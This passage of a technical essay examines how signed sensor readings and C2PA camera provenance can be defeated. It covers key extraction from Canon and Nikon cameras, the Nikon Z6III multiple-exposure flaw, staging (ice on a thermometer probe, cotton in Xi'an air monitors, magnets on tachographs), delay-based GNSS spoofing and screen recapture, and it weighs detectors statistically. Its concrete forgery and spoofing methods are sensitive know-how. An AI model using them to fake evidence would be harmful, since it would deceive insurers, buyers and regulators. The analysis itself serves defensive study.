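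*Toward Sensor Measurement Reliability in Blockchains* describes a design for chilled packages that is close to what the cold store needs. A security module signs each temperature before the device's main controller can access it, so rigged software on the controller can withhold readings but not change them. The module signs a recently published value from the Ethereum blockchain along with the temperature. This dates the reading to a window of 72 to 180 seconds, with a stated probability of 99.98%, even against an attacker who invests six billion dollars. The design assumes that the manufacturer is trustworthy and that any physical attack will trigger protections that disable the device. The second assumption is hard to rely on, because the device spends days in other people's lorries, where they could tamper with it.

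SensorGuard-RV, from November 2026, removes the driver from the trusted path. Noori and Shepherd built it on a reprogrammable chip with an accelerometer. Trusted software sets up the accelerometer, then flips a hardware switch that only a reset can undo. From then on, a fixed circuit controls the sensor. Other software can request a reading but can't see the raw response or change the settings.

The circuit encrypts each reading and adds a tag, a value that nobody can compute without a secret key. Ordinary software carries this packet to the processor, where a new instruction checks the tag and a running count before it releases the reading. If the packet was altered on the way, the instruction returns zero. A genuine reading can also be zero, so the program must also check a status flag.

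Noori and Shepherd measured what this costs:

| | Without protection | SensorGuard-RV |
|---|---|---|
| Readings fetched per second | 18,057 | 19,015 |
| Logic blocks on the chip | 1,954 | 5,104 |
| Estimated power | 118 mW | 368 mW |

The protected version is 5.3% faster, probably because a fixed circuit replaces slow software. The experiment changed the circuit and the encryption together, so it can't separate their effects. A protected reading takes 51.9 microseconds, including 0.3 for encryption and decryption. This is fast enough for the accelerometer, which produces 100 new readings a second.

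Power use could be a problem. The prototype draws an estimated extra 250 mW, which adds up to 2.5 watt-hours over the cold store's ten-hour night, a lot for a small battery. The estimate comes from design software, and a purpose-built chip would probably use less.

SensorGuard-RV would also not satisfy the buyer by itself. Both ends of the protected path are inside one device and share a secret key, so the tag authenticates the reading to the processor but to nobody outside. The program that receives the reading would still have to sign it, and the design does not attest that program. The design also does not cover physical attacks on the accelerometer or the wires to it, so the circuit that always supplies 3 °C would work here too. To avoid relying on the wire, a manufacturer has to sign inside the sensor, as the ETH Zurich chip does.

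### Keys taken from Canon and Nikon cameras

Before C2PA existed, Canon and Nikon each offered police forces, insurers and news agencies their own system for authenticating photographs. ElcomSoft (2010), a Moscow company that makes forensic software, announced on 30 November that it had extracted secret keys from Canon EOS cameras. It used them to sign manipulated pictures, which Canon's own checking software accepted as original.

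According to slides from the security conference TROOPERS, all cameras of the same model had the same key in one version of Canon's system, so a single camera was enough to forge pictures from any of them. In 1993, Friedman had proposed giving every camera its own key to prevent this.

On 28 April 2011, Katalov reported in *Nikon Image Authentication System* that ElcomSoft had also extracted the signing key from a Nikon camera, and listed nine affected models, from the D200 to the D3X. According to Katalov, Nikon replied only with a standard message referring ElcomSoft to its dealer, and Canon had still not fixed its system after almost half a year. The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* reproduces a notice in which Nikon USA confirms that other websites had reported a vulnerability and attributes the findings to a third party.

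ElcomSoft had a commercial interest in the publicity. But it published its forged pictures, and anyone with the manufacturers' software could check them.

### The Nikon Z6III

Nikon tried again with C2PA on 27 August 2025, when it released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III along with a new Authenticity Service for news organisations and other professionals. Nikon (2025) said the service would let users "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

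About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that it didn't. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* attributes the flaw to multiple exposure, an ordinary function that merges several pictures into one. The function accepted a picture from a second camera that didn't have signing enabled. The Z6III signed the result, although it had captured nothing visible in it, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the file. In the following weeks, Horshack also got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

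This failure was different from the one in 2011. Horshack didn't extract the key or alter the firmware, so attestation would have shown approved code on a genuine camera, but that code was missing a rule. According to Nikon's launch notice, the camera doesn't add provenance information to pictures that users edit in the camera, so Nikon had considered at least some ways a picture can stop being a direct capture. It evidently didn't apply the same caution to multiple exposure.

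Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service the next day without describing the fault, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). The suspension stopped new cameras from getting certificates. But according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's cloud service, which removed the certificate.

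Later in September, Nikon told users by email that it would revoke every certificate it had issued since the launch. The signed pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance, even if the photographer had never used multiple exposure. Verification tools that did not check for revocation still accepted them. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could.

The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). A lasting fix will probably need new firmware, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out. Firmware 2.01 for the Z6III came out on 14 October 2026, but the change list in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) mentions neither multiple exposure nor provenance.

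The repair looks simple in principle. PetaPixel suggests that the camera could reject unsigned pictures as ingredients or, as Horshack proposed, not sign merged pictures at all. More generally, for every function that can pass data to the signer, including imports, previews, test modes and in-camera editing, a builder should check whether the data came straight from the sensor.

Some owners will never install an update, and attestation would help in those cases. An authority that receives a report of each camera's firmware could refuse certificates to any camera still running version 2.00.

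### C2PA's assurance levels

C2PA certifies products through its conformance programme and publishes a list of those that pass. Applicants describe how their product generates and stores keys, and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse. The product then receives an assurance level, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* defines as the level of confidence that the claims the product signs "reflect its intended behavior".

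The C2PA conformance programme started with two levels. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate vendor SSL.com, Level 1 has more flexible requirements, while Level 2 requires hardware protection for the keys and "dynamic security evidence". This means a Level 2 product has to keep supplying evidence about its state and can't rely on a description written once for the application. Level 2 is therefore much closer to attestation.

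If a product meets Level 2, extracting its key should be much harder than it was on the old Canon and Nikon cameras. The level is weaker evidence against a mistake like the one in the Z6III, because a camera can work as intended and still have a flaw its designers overlooked. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the highest level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Yet Golaszewski and colleagues showed that the Pixel 10 Pro's signature did not cover the location. Someone judging a photograph should ask for the device's assurance level and, separately, which parts of the file the signature covers and which camera functions can lead to a signature.

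### Which devices sign by default

The Pixel 10's camera app signs its JPEG photographs by default. Owners of dedicated cameras usually have to do something first, and often to pay:

- **Sony** requires a licence, which costs $24.99 a year in the United States. Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service* reports that Sony opened its cloud checking service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, under a separate subscription.
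- **Canon** began offering a system for news organisations in May 2026, for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, as Canon (2026) announced. Signing needs paid activation. Canon also warns that the capture time comes from the camera's internal clock and may be wrong.
- **Nikon** had users import a certificate into the Z6III and switch the function on, as Nikon's manual describes, before it suspended the service.
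- **Leica** builds a dedicated signing chip into its supported cameras, where most other makers add signing through firmware. The Phoblographer takes this to mean that anyone who buys one can use it.

California's AB 853 may change this. As signed in October 2025, it requires cameras, phones and other capture devices to embed provenance data by default, as far as technically feasible, if they are first produced for sale in the state from 2028 onwards. That would reverse the current practice at Sony and Canon, where owners have to ask for signing and pay for it.

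## When the scene itself is arranged

At 19:50 the wholesaler puts a block of ice next to the probe of thermometer 0417. The cooling unit is failing, and during the night the pallets by the door warm to 8 °C. The thermometer runs approved code, nobody has copied its key, and in the morning the buyer receives all 61 readings, none above 4.1 °C. Every signature, count and attestation report passes. The thermometer also measured correctly, because the air at its probe was that cold.

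This is called staging. A short argument from information theory shows why a stronger signature or a better chip would not have helped the buyer.

### The information argument

Let *X* be the state of the world the buyer cares about, here the temperature of the stock through the night. Let *S* be the physical signal at the sensor, here the heat the probe exchanges with the air around it. Let *R* be the signed record, with all its readings, times, counts, signatures and attestation reports.

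The thermometer has no contact with the pallets except through its probe. *R* therefore depends on *X* only through *S*, and the three form a chain:

*X* → *S* → *R*

Information theorists write *I(X; R)* for the amount that someone learns about *X*, on average, by seeing *R*. It is zero if the two have nothing to do with each other. For any chain of this kind, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

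*I(X; R)* ≤ *I(X; S)*

The proof is short. What *S* and *R* together reveal about *X* can be added up in two orders, starting with *S* or starting with *R*:

*I(X; S)* + *I(X; R | S)* = *I(X; R)* + *I(X; S | R)*

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows *S* learns nothing more about *X* from *R*, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows. The chip can hash, sign or encrypt the signal and may lose information about the stock, but it can't add any.

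Now compare two nights. On one, the stock stays cold. On the other, it gets warm and there is ice by the probe. If *S* is the same on both nights, the thermometer produces the same record, or, where it uses random numbers, each possible record with the same probability. Whatever rule the buyer applies to the record,

P(accept | cold stock) = P(accept | warm stock with ice)

A buyer who accepts every genuine night of this kind must also accept every staged one. Longer keys and better software for analysing the record don't change this.

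The record is still useful because it rules out one of the ways the stock could have been warm. Suppose that before seeing it, the buyer gives a 90% chance to cold stock, 9% to warm stock without ice and 1% to warm stock with ice. Without ice, the probe would have detected warm stock, so the record eliminates the 9%. The chance that the stock was cold rises to 90/91, or 98.9%. If the buyer had started with 5% for each of the two bad cases, perhaps because the wholesaler was close to bankruptcy, the same record would raise the chance to only 90/95, or 94.7%. The buyer can't determine from the record which starting estimates are right.

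### Where the argument stops

The argument assumes that *R* is all the buyer has. A lorry driver who noticed that the boxes felt warm is a separate source of information about *X*, as is a second thermometer by the door. The buyer can include the second thermometer's signal in *S*. The argument then applies to both signals together, but the wholesaler has to get both right.

It also assumes that the two nights give exactly the same signal, but a staged night often doesn't match a normal one that closely. A working cooling unit switches on and off, so the air at the back wall might rise and fall by half a degree every twenty minutes. Next to a block of ice, the temperature could be nearly flat. A buyer who has seen a month of normal nights might notice the difference.

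Signing is useful here because it forces the wholesaler to make the probe itself warm and cool on schedule. Otherwise he could add the missing rise and fall with a text editor.

A coarse record gives some of this advantage back to the wholesaler. Thermometer 0417 takes a reading every ten minutes and rounds it to a tenth of a degree, so two signals that differ at the probe can produce the same 61 numbers. He only has to match what the thermometer records. If it took a reading every ten seconds, he would have more to imitate.

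### A thousand submissions

How much signing helps depends on how cheats respond to it. A hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 photographs of damaged goods. Of these, 880 are genuine, 100 show damage added with editing software, and 20 show damage staged for the camera. The insurer accepts them all, so 12% of the photographs it accepts are false.

The insurer then demands photographs that a camera signed at capture. Assume that this blocks every edit, that all the genuine claimants can comply, and that staging always works. If *k* of the 100 editors turn to staging and the rest give up, the false share of the accepted photographs is

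(20 + *k*) / (900 + *k*)

| What the 100 editors do | Accepted | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit as before, with no signing required | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Give up once signing is required | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Half give up, half turn to staging | 950 | 70 | 7.4% |
| All turn to staging | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% |

The 2.2% figure, which someone selling the system would naturally quote, is right only if none of the 100 editors adapts. To keep the false share below 5%, the insurer needs at least 74 of them to give up.

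The insurer does somewhat better if staging is imperfect and can sometimes be detected. Suppose half the editors have turned to staging, and the insurer finds a test that catches 60% of staged photographs but also rejects 5% of genuine ones. It then accepts 836 genuine and 28 staged photographs, a false share of 3.2%. But 44 of the 86 people it turns away are honest, so a failed test justifies an in-person inspection but not an accusation of fraud.

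### Three kinds of staging

The wholesaler who puts ice by the probe changes the temperature there, so the reading is accurate only for the few centimetres around the sensor, not for the whole room. This kind of staging is usually local, and a sensor a few metres away would give a different reading.

Someone can also **act out an event**. A courier puts a parcel on a doorstep, photographs it and takes it back to the van. A contractor fits a new pump, photographs it and then puts the old one back. In both cases everything in the picture is real, and a second camera beside the first would record the same thing. What is false is the assumption that the parcel or the pump stayed there, so the evidence against it lies in what happened after the capture. (Showing the camera a picture of a parcel, which is recapture, saves the courier even the trip to the door.)

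The wholesaler might instead **choose a misleading place or moment**. He could hang the thermometer where the cooling unit blows on it, or show the buyer readings from the coldest week of the year. He hasn't interfered with anything and the readings are accurate, but they don't measure what the buyer wants to know. The false perspective that Friedman warned about is this kind of staging.

Putting the thermometer in a misleading place is the hardest of these to prove deliberate, since people also choose bad places by accident. In the cold store calculation, it increases *d*, the allowance for food warmer than the probe. The buyer can deal with this by agreeing on the thermometer's position beforehand, but the wholesaler can still bring in ice afterwards.

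### A hair dryer, an ice cube and a cup of coffee

An attacker can alter the quantity a probe measures with very little equipment. Shrestha, Saxena and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Contextual Proximity Detection in the Face of Context-Manipulating Adversaries*, using a security scheme for devices such as car keys. Thieves can unlock a parked car by relaying radio messages between it and its distant key, even though both devices are genuine and the cryptography is intact. In one proposed defence, the car and the key each measure their surroundings and protect the measurements with secret keys. The car unlocks only if the two sets of measurements match.

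The researchers therefore tried to give a sensor at the car's end whatever surroundings the key was in, without touching its hardware or software. They put a sensor of their own beside it, so that they could watch the value while they adjusted it:

| Change | Tool | From | To | Held for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer | 1,875-watt hair dryer | 26 to 27 °C | 35 °C and 40 °C | Almost 2 minutes |
| Colder | Ice cube | About 30 °C | 25 °C | More than 1 minute |
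| More humid | Hot coffee | 55% | 65% | 106 seconds |

They rubbed the ice on the sensor until the reading fell below 20 °C, let the air warm the sensor, and rubbed gently again when the reading reached about 25.2 °C. This kept the temperature within 0.3 °C of the target. For carbon monoxide, they sprayed an aerosol near the sensor and waited. The reading jumped, then took more than 30 seconds to drop by one part per million, which left plenty of time for an attack.

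Some sensors calculate altitude from air pressure. Shrestha and colleagues put one in a plastic bag and pumped air out, which raised its altitude reading by more than 60 metres without moving it. Pumping air in lowered the reading, and they could hold the lower reading for almost 14 seconds.

To estimate how often such manipulation would make a car accept a key that was somewhere else, they then altered recorded data from pairs of devices that had been apart. Without manipulation, a system that compares temperature, humidity, gas and altitude together wrongly accepted 7.5% of these pairs. Matching the temperature raised this to 8.3% and matching the humidity to 15.3%, but matching the altitude raised it to 55.1%, evidently because the system relied mostly on altitude.

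When the attacker matched altitude and at least one other quantity, wrong acceptances ranged from 64.7% to 100%. Those figures need some caution because they come from altered data that the household tools couldn't reproduce. The air pump works only if the sensor is in a bag, and the researchers admit that controlling temperature, humidity or gas in the bag is very difficult. The tools also interfere with each other. A hair dryer dries the air and makes noise, and hot coffee both warms and moistens the sensor. Several different sensors are therefore a real obstacle to an attacker with household tools, though the researchers expect that a more sophisticated attacker could manage other combinations.

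The wholesaler has to keep his probe cold for ten hours, while these experiments lasted a minute or two. But his job is easier in other ways. He only has to keep the probe below 5 °C, not within 0.3 °C of a particular temperature, and he is in his own building at night.

### Cotton in the air monitors of Xi'an

In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an did something similar to an air-quality station in Chang'an district, one of thirteen state-controlled stations in the city. The station automatically measured particles in the air and sent its data every hour to the national monitoring centre, which published them live.

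In February 2016, workers moved the station to the roof of a university building. A local official used the move to get a key and memorise the password to the monitors, according to *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary of the court judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations law portal. He and others then went in repeatedly and stuffed cotton yarn into the air samplers, which reduced the airflow and lowered the particle readings.

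Caixin Global's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) identifies the official as the head of the district's air-monitoring unit. Trial documents show that he blocked the samplers 12 times between 5 February and 6 March, and had three subordinates do so another 12 times. He told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

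The cotton was a crude tool, and its effect is visible in the readings. Between 19:00 and 22:00 on 5 March, the station's reading for PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) fell by 41%, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%, from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading rose from 188 to 426 within an hour, while the others barely changed. A change in the weather could not have caused these swings at one station without affecting its neighbours.

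The monitoring centre noticed the low figures in an audit on 5 March, and two of the subordinates went back on 7 and 9 March to delete surveillance footage. By then the centre had published the false data. The environment ministry used them in its rankings of 74 cities for February, March and the first quarter.

In June 2017 the Xi'an Intermediate People's Court sentenced five people to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer information system. The disruption consisted of blocking a sampler's air inlet with cotton. The court reasoned that the sampler is an integral part of the monitoring system, so blocking it made the system malfunction.

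The Xi'an case shows how the two kinds of fraud can go together. The court summary doesn't mention signed readings, so the case isn't an example of someone getting around a signature. Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) adds that the officials also used a password to alter data on computers connected to the ministry's servers. Signing at the sampler could have exposed those alterations but not the cotton, and officials under orders to do whatever it takes would presumably have used more of it. The other two of the seven people jailed came from Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, where an official had also put cotton in the monitoring equipment.

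### Magnets on tachographs

European lorries carry an instrument called a tachograph, whose data are much better protected. It records when a driver drives and rests, so that police can enforce the limits on driving time. In the digital version, a motion sensor on the gearbox sends an encrypted signal by cable to a recording unit in the cab. The unit stores the data and copies them to the driver's personal smart card.

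Drivers found that they could put a strong magnet next to a tachograph's motion sensor. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) explains that the sensor then fails to detect that the vehicle is moving. The technical annex makes clear that the magnet acts before the signal is encrypted, although the main text describes it as altering the encrypted signal. The sensor detects no movement and encrypts that result correctly, so the tachograph records the driver as resting even when the vehicle is travelling at 80 km/h. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported one such case in Rochdale, England, where magistrates fined a driver £200 in October 2009.

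Nobody has measured how common this was. Two European enforcement bodies told the Commission informally that magnets and devices inserted into the cable to change the signal together made up around 30% of tachograph offences, and that misuse of driver cards made up about 40%. Card misuse is also staging in a way, since a driver who works on a colleague's card, for instance, is using a genuine card to record the wrong person.

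The encryption may still have helped. Police, enforcement authorities and transport firms widely believed that digital tachographs had reduced fraud compared with the old paper discs, although the Commission found little quantitative evidence. The insurer's table is consistent with that belief, because fraud can fall overall while staging makes up a larger share of what remains.

The Commission's assessment also contains a formula for deciding whether cheating pays, which it takes from the economist Gary Becker. If *u* is the benefit, *p* the probability of getting caught, *P* the penalty and *c* the cost of the equipment, the expected gain is

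(1 − *p*)*u* − *pP* − *c*

Suppose a driver already owns the magnet, gains €150 from skipping a rest if he isn't caught, and has a 2% chance of being caught. Fines for the most serious infringements ranged from €58.23 in Malta to €5,000 or more in countries such as Germany and Ireland. The driver gains about €146 on average with the Maltese fine, and still gains €47 with a €5,000 fine. If the chance of being caught rises to 5%, he loses €107.50 on average with the €5,000 fine. The benefit and the probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why an instrument that leaves evidence of the magnet can matter more than a bigger fine.

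Even the original tachographs recorded some evidence of tampering. If a driver attaches a magnet while travelling at 80 km/h, the record shows the lorry stopping instantly, which is physically impossible, and officers can find this at a roadside check. A driver who attaches the magnet while parked doesn't leave this evidence.

The EU then required a second source of evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1266/2009* (2009) made three relevant changes, all for equipment from 1 October 2012:

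- The tachograph has to compare the motion sensor with at least one independent source of information about the vehicle's movement.
- If the motion sensor gives a speed of zero and an independent source contradicts it for more than one uninterrupted minute, the tachograph records a "Vehicle Motion Conflict".
- The motion sensor must be immune to magnetic fields, or must react to a field that disturbs it so that the tachograph stores a fault.

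In the terms of the information argument, the regulation enlarges *S* without using stronger cryptography. A magnet on the gearbox changes only one of the two signals, so a moving lorry no longer produces the same record as a parked one.

The regulation had gaps. Operators didn't have to replace tachographs that were already installed. It requires tachographs to record a conflict only when the recorded speed is zero. Some of the devices that people insert into the cable reduce the recorded speed without setting it to zero, and in those cases manufacturers may choose whether the tachograph records a conflict. In 2011 the Commission expected the new rules to make manipulation "more complicated, but not impossible".

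Later legislation replaced the regulation and required the independent source to include a satellite navigation receiver, which a driver can also spoof.

### A false position from genuine satellites

A satellite navigation receiver measures a scene made up of radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of transmission. The receiver works out its distance from at least four satellites by comparing when their signals arrive, and calculates its position from those distances. In a spoofing attack, someone transmits imitation signals that are stronger than the real ones.

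Spoofing of satellite navigation (GNSS) signals has become common. Inside GNSS's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025) reports that a growing number of users, including in civil aviation, experience daily position errors of hundreds of kilometres, particularly around the Baltic Sea, the Black Sea and parts of the Middle East.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began authenticating its messages as an operational service on 24 July 2025. Its satellites send an authentication code with the data and release the key for checking it a little later, when the key can no longer be used for a forgery. According to the European Commission's *Galileo Leads the Way in GNSS Spoofing Protection with OSNMA* (2025), this lets receivers verify that a signal "genuinely originates from Galileo".

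An authentic Galileo message can still produce a false position, because the position also depends on when the message arrives. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022, *Cryptography Is Not Enough*) built a device that receives the real signals near the victim's receiver, delays each satellite's signal by a chosen amount and retransmits it with the message unchanged.

Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the device delays one satellite's signal by 10 microseconds, that satellite seems 3 km further away than it is. To fake a position, the attacker works out how much earlier or later each signal would arrive there. Suppose the differences for four satellites are −20, 0, 15 and 40 microseconds. He can't make a signal arrive early, but he can delay all of them equally without changing the calculated position, because the receiver has no precise clock of its own and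 only compares the signals with each other. So he adds 20 to each difference and uses delays of 0, 20, 35 and 60 microseconds.

The whole process takes less than 24 milliseconds. Galileo's delayed release of keys does not prevent it, because receivers tolerate errors of 18 seconds or more in their own clocks. With equipment costing under $1,500, Motallebighomi and colleagues made a commercial receiver report positions almost 4,000 km from its true location. They also made a stationary receiver appear to travel 2.43 km around a reservoir.

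They ran these tests on ordinary, unauthenticated signals because commercial receivers couldn't yet check the codes in 2022. They also assumed a receiver that doesn't look for physical signs of spoofing, such as a change in the signal itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every current receiver would be fooled, but it does show that checking the messages alone isn't enough. *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols* had already made that point about rebroadcast signals. In *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA*, the Galileo service centre (GSC) acknowledges that OSNMA "does not prevent spoofing", but says it helps receivers identify data that lack authentication.

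The same applies to the location in a signed photograph. Even if the signature covers the location, a phone next to a spoofing device will sign whatever location it calculates.

Smart tachographs already use Galileo's authenticated messages. A driver who wants to record a rest while driving on the motorway now needs a false satellite signal that places the lorry in a car park, as well as a magnet, if his sensor is still vulnerable to one. He can easily get close to the receiver, but the equipment costs far more than a magnet, and he has to coordinate the false signal with the magnet. If the signal starts two minutes after the lorry moves off, the tachograph has already recorded a conflict between the sensor reading and the satellite position.

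## Recording a screen or a loudspeaker

Recapture is a form of staging in which someone photographs a screen. A forger can edit a photograph, display it full-screen on a television and photograph it from close enough to keep the edge of the set out of view. The camera then signs the result as a new photograph. This is much like delaying Galileo's signals, where a device plays genuine broadcasts back to a receiver at the wrong moments. Recapture gives a forger more freedom than the courier with the parcel had, because a screen can show things that nobody could act out.

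### From copied films to signed fakes

Film and music companies met this problem first. They encrypted what they sold so that only approved players could open it. But a player has to turn a film into light and sound for people to watch it, and a camcorder in the room can record both. The industry called this the analog hole. In 2002 and 2003, American film studios publicly discussed laws to close it, probably by requiring recorders to block anything that looked like a commercial film. By 2009 their trade association was advising teachers who wanted a clip from a DVD to film the television rather than break the disc's encryption.

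*Mitigating S-RAHA* (Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes dating and messaging apps that block screenshots of private pictures. A recipient can still photograph the screen with a second phone and forward the result like any other photograph. Similarly, a screen capture of a picture does not keep its C2PA provenance record, according to *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026).

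In all these cases, re-recording removes the mark or lock from real content. A signing camera that records false content from a screen instead gives it a genuine mark. The forger also has an easier time than the film pirate, because the pirate's customers can compare the copy with the original, while nobody has an original to compare with the forgery.

If an AI generator attaches a signed record to its pictures, a forger can replace that record with a camera's by photographing the picture on a screen. A watermark in the picture itself may survive. Sood and colleagues cite two research groups that designed watermarks to withstand this kind of recapture. A camera-signed picture with an AI watermark across the whole image is therefore probably a recapture, but a forger can avoid leaving this evidence by using a generator that doesn't add a watermark.

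Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, tested how convincing recaptures are. In one example, they erase a wallet from a photograph, show the edited version on a television and photograph the screen with a phone. For a user study, they mixed eight original photographs with eight recaptured from large televisions and asked 43 people which were which. The participants knew that some were recaptures, but they got 50.15% right on average, where guessing would give 50%.

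The participants spotted 44% of the recaptures and wrongly rejected about 44% of the originals. (The paper gives the second figure as 56.1%, but that fits the overall accuracy only if it is the share of originals they accepted.) They viewed the pictures on a 14-inch laptop, which hides some fine detail, so an investigator who zooms in might do better. Most people who see a photograph in the news don't zoom in and haven't been warned that it might be a recapture.

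If the light from a screen exactly matched the light from a real scene, the information argument would apply, and no one could tell from the file which one the camera had recorded. Actual screens don't match real scenes this closely. They are flat, usually close to the camera, and made of pixels, and they don't normally react to what happens in front of them.

### Friedman's focus distance

Friedman had thought of recapture by 1993. His camera adds a border to each picture and signs the two together. The border includes the distance at which the lens is focused and the aperture (the size of the opening that lets in light). He wanted these to help catch people "taking close-up pictures of a modified photo".

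The aperture matters because it affects how much of a scene is sharp. Let *F* be the focal length of the lens, *N* the aperture number, and *c* the largest blur on the sensor that still looks sharp. Photographers calculate

*H* = *F*² / (*N* × *c*)

and a lens focused at a distance *s*, smaller than *H*, gives a sharp picture of everything from about *Hs*/(*H* + *s*) to *Hs*/(*H* − *s*).

A signed picture might show a street that is sharp from a lamp post five metres away to the church at the far end, while its border gives a focusing distance of 2 m and an aperture of f/2. With a 50 mm lens and *c* at 0.03 mm, a usual value for a full-frame camera, *H* is 41.7 m and the sharp range runs from 1.91 to 2.10 m. At those settings a real street would be blurred, but a flat picture of a street, two metres from the lens, would be sharp all over. Friedman's border doesn't include the focal length,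 so a builder whose camera takes zoom lenses should add it.

Some recaptures pass this test. If the fake is a portrait of someone standing two metres away, the forger can photograph it from two metres. Small lenses also weaken the test. For a phone with a 7 mm lens at f/1.8 and *c* at 0.008 mm, *H* is only 3.4 m, and when the phone focuses there, everything from 1.7 m to the horizon is sharp. A forger could project the street onto a wall two metres away and set the focus to 3.4 m. Both the wall and a real street would look sharp at that setting.

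The forger can screw a close-up lens onto a camera that has a filter thread. A two-dioptre lens brings a print half a metre away into focus while the camera's own lens is set to infinity. The camera then signs a focus distance of "infinity", which accurately records the lens setting.

### Stripes and soft edges

A screen is a grid of dots and a camera sensor is a grid of pixels. When the dots' image on the sensor has nearly the same spacing as the pixels, the picture can show moiré, a pattern of stripes that isn't in either grid. If the image of each dot is 1.05 pixels wide, the dots and pixels move out of alignment and back every 21 pixels, so the stripes are 21 pixels apart.

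A forger who sees stripes can move the camera, use a finer screen or put the lens slightly out of focus. Defocusing softens the edges of objects, which are already softer than in an ordinary photograph because the picture has passed through a camera twice. Many detectors therefore check edges too. Sood and colleagues describe an earlier detector that caught over 99% of recaptures using two measurements of edge blur, although its developers tested it only on LCD screens under controlled conditions. Liu and colleagues object that most detectors of this type need training on the exact model of display. A forger can choose a model that the detector wasn't trained on, or photograph a print instead.

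In April 2026, Sood and colleagues published a detector of their own, meant to stop people forwarding pictures photographed from a screen. They took 1,500 original smartphone photographs, displayed originals on various LCD and OLED screens, and photographed them again with different phones to get 1,500 recaptures. They trained a neural network whose first layer starts out with standard filters for finding edges. On 450 pictures that they had kept back, half of them recaptures, it classified 445 correctly, or 98.89%. (The separate error rates they give, 1.78% of originals and 0.89% of recaptures, imply six mistakes rather than five.)

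According to the paper, the missed recaptures came from high-end OLED displays, photographed almost straight on in a room about as bright as the display. This weakness is more serious than it looks from the 0.89% figure. Sood and colleagues photographed their screens from 20 to 50 cm away at angles of 15° to 45°, but a forger would normally shoot straight on, because a picture taken at an angle looks distorted. Their test therefore contains few examples of the method a careful forger would use, and the detector's known failures involve that method. They also say the detector needs more testing on printed photographs and DSLR cameras, which matter for checking press pictures.

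### One recapture in a thousand

Even if the detector were as accurate in use as in the test, most of the images it flags could be genuine. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 images, of which 100 are recaptures, and the detector is right about 98.89% of the recaptures and 98.89% of the genuine images. It catches 99 of the 100 recaptures, but it also flags 1.11% of the other 99,900 images, which is 1,109 genuine images. Of the 1,208 flagged images, about 8% are recaptures.

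The result depends heavily on how common recaptures are:

| Recaptures among 100,000 images | Caught | False alarms | Share of flagged images that are recaptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 1,109 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 1,099 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 9,889 | 999 | 91% |

Sood and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 1.78% for originals, which would lower the 8% in the first row to 5%. They also list a commercial app, VeraSnap, that checks for recapture when it takes the picture, with a detection rate above 96% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If one picture in a thousand were a recapture, only about 2% of the app's alarms would be correct.

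Half the alarms in the first row would be right only if the false alarm rate were about 0.1%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 genuine photographs with no false alarms, but Sood and colleagues tested 225.

The false alarms also tend to come from pictures taken under fluorescent or LED lights, pictures of reflective surfaces, and close-ups with a blurred background. Someone photographing a cracked windscreen in a garage could be flagged every time, so asking for another picture may not clear them.

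On these numbers, only about one in 89,000 images that pass would be a recapture, assuming forgers submit the first picture they produce. But a forger with access to the detector can try different screens, angles and lighting, and submit only a picture that passes.

### Measuring depth

Liu and colleagues built their detector, Scoop, around the fact that a television is flat even when the scene on it looks deep. Scoop uses a depth sensor that sends out light and works out distances from the light that returns. Many recent iPhones and some Android phones have this kind of sensor. The design assumes that the camera is trustworthy, so a forger can't inject an image behind the lens.

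Flatness alone would be a poor test because walls and floors are flat too. Scoop therefore compares the sensor's depth map with one from a neural network that estimates depth from the photograph alone, much as a viewer would. Both maps are flat for a real wall, but for a street shown on a television, only the sensor's map is flat. Scoop divides the scene into surfaces and marks those where the maps disagree.

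It thus relies on the network mistaking the screen for the scene it shows. Liu and colleagues found that the networks they tried recognised a flat surface when the television's frame was visible, but all of them estimated the depth of the scene on the screen when the frame was hidden. If the network can recognise a recapture, a viewer usually can too.

They tested Scoop on 78 recaptures, from three televisions, a projector and cardboard cutouts, and on 44 ordinary scenes:

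| Depth data | Recaptures caught | Ordinary scenes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 14 Pro | 94.81% | About 2% |
| iPhone 14 Pro, reduced to 320 × 180 | 90.91% | 17.78% |
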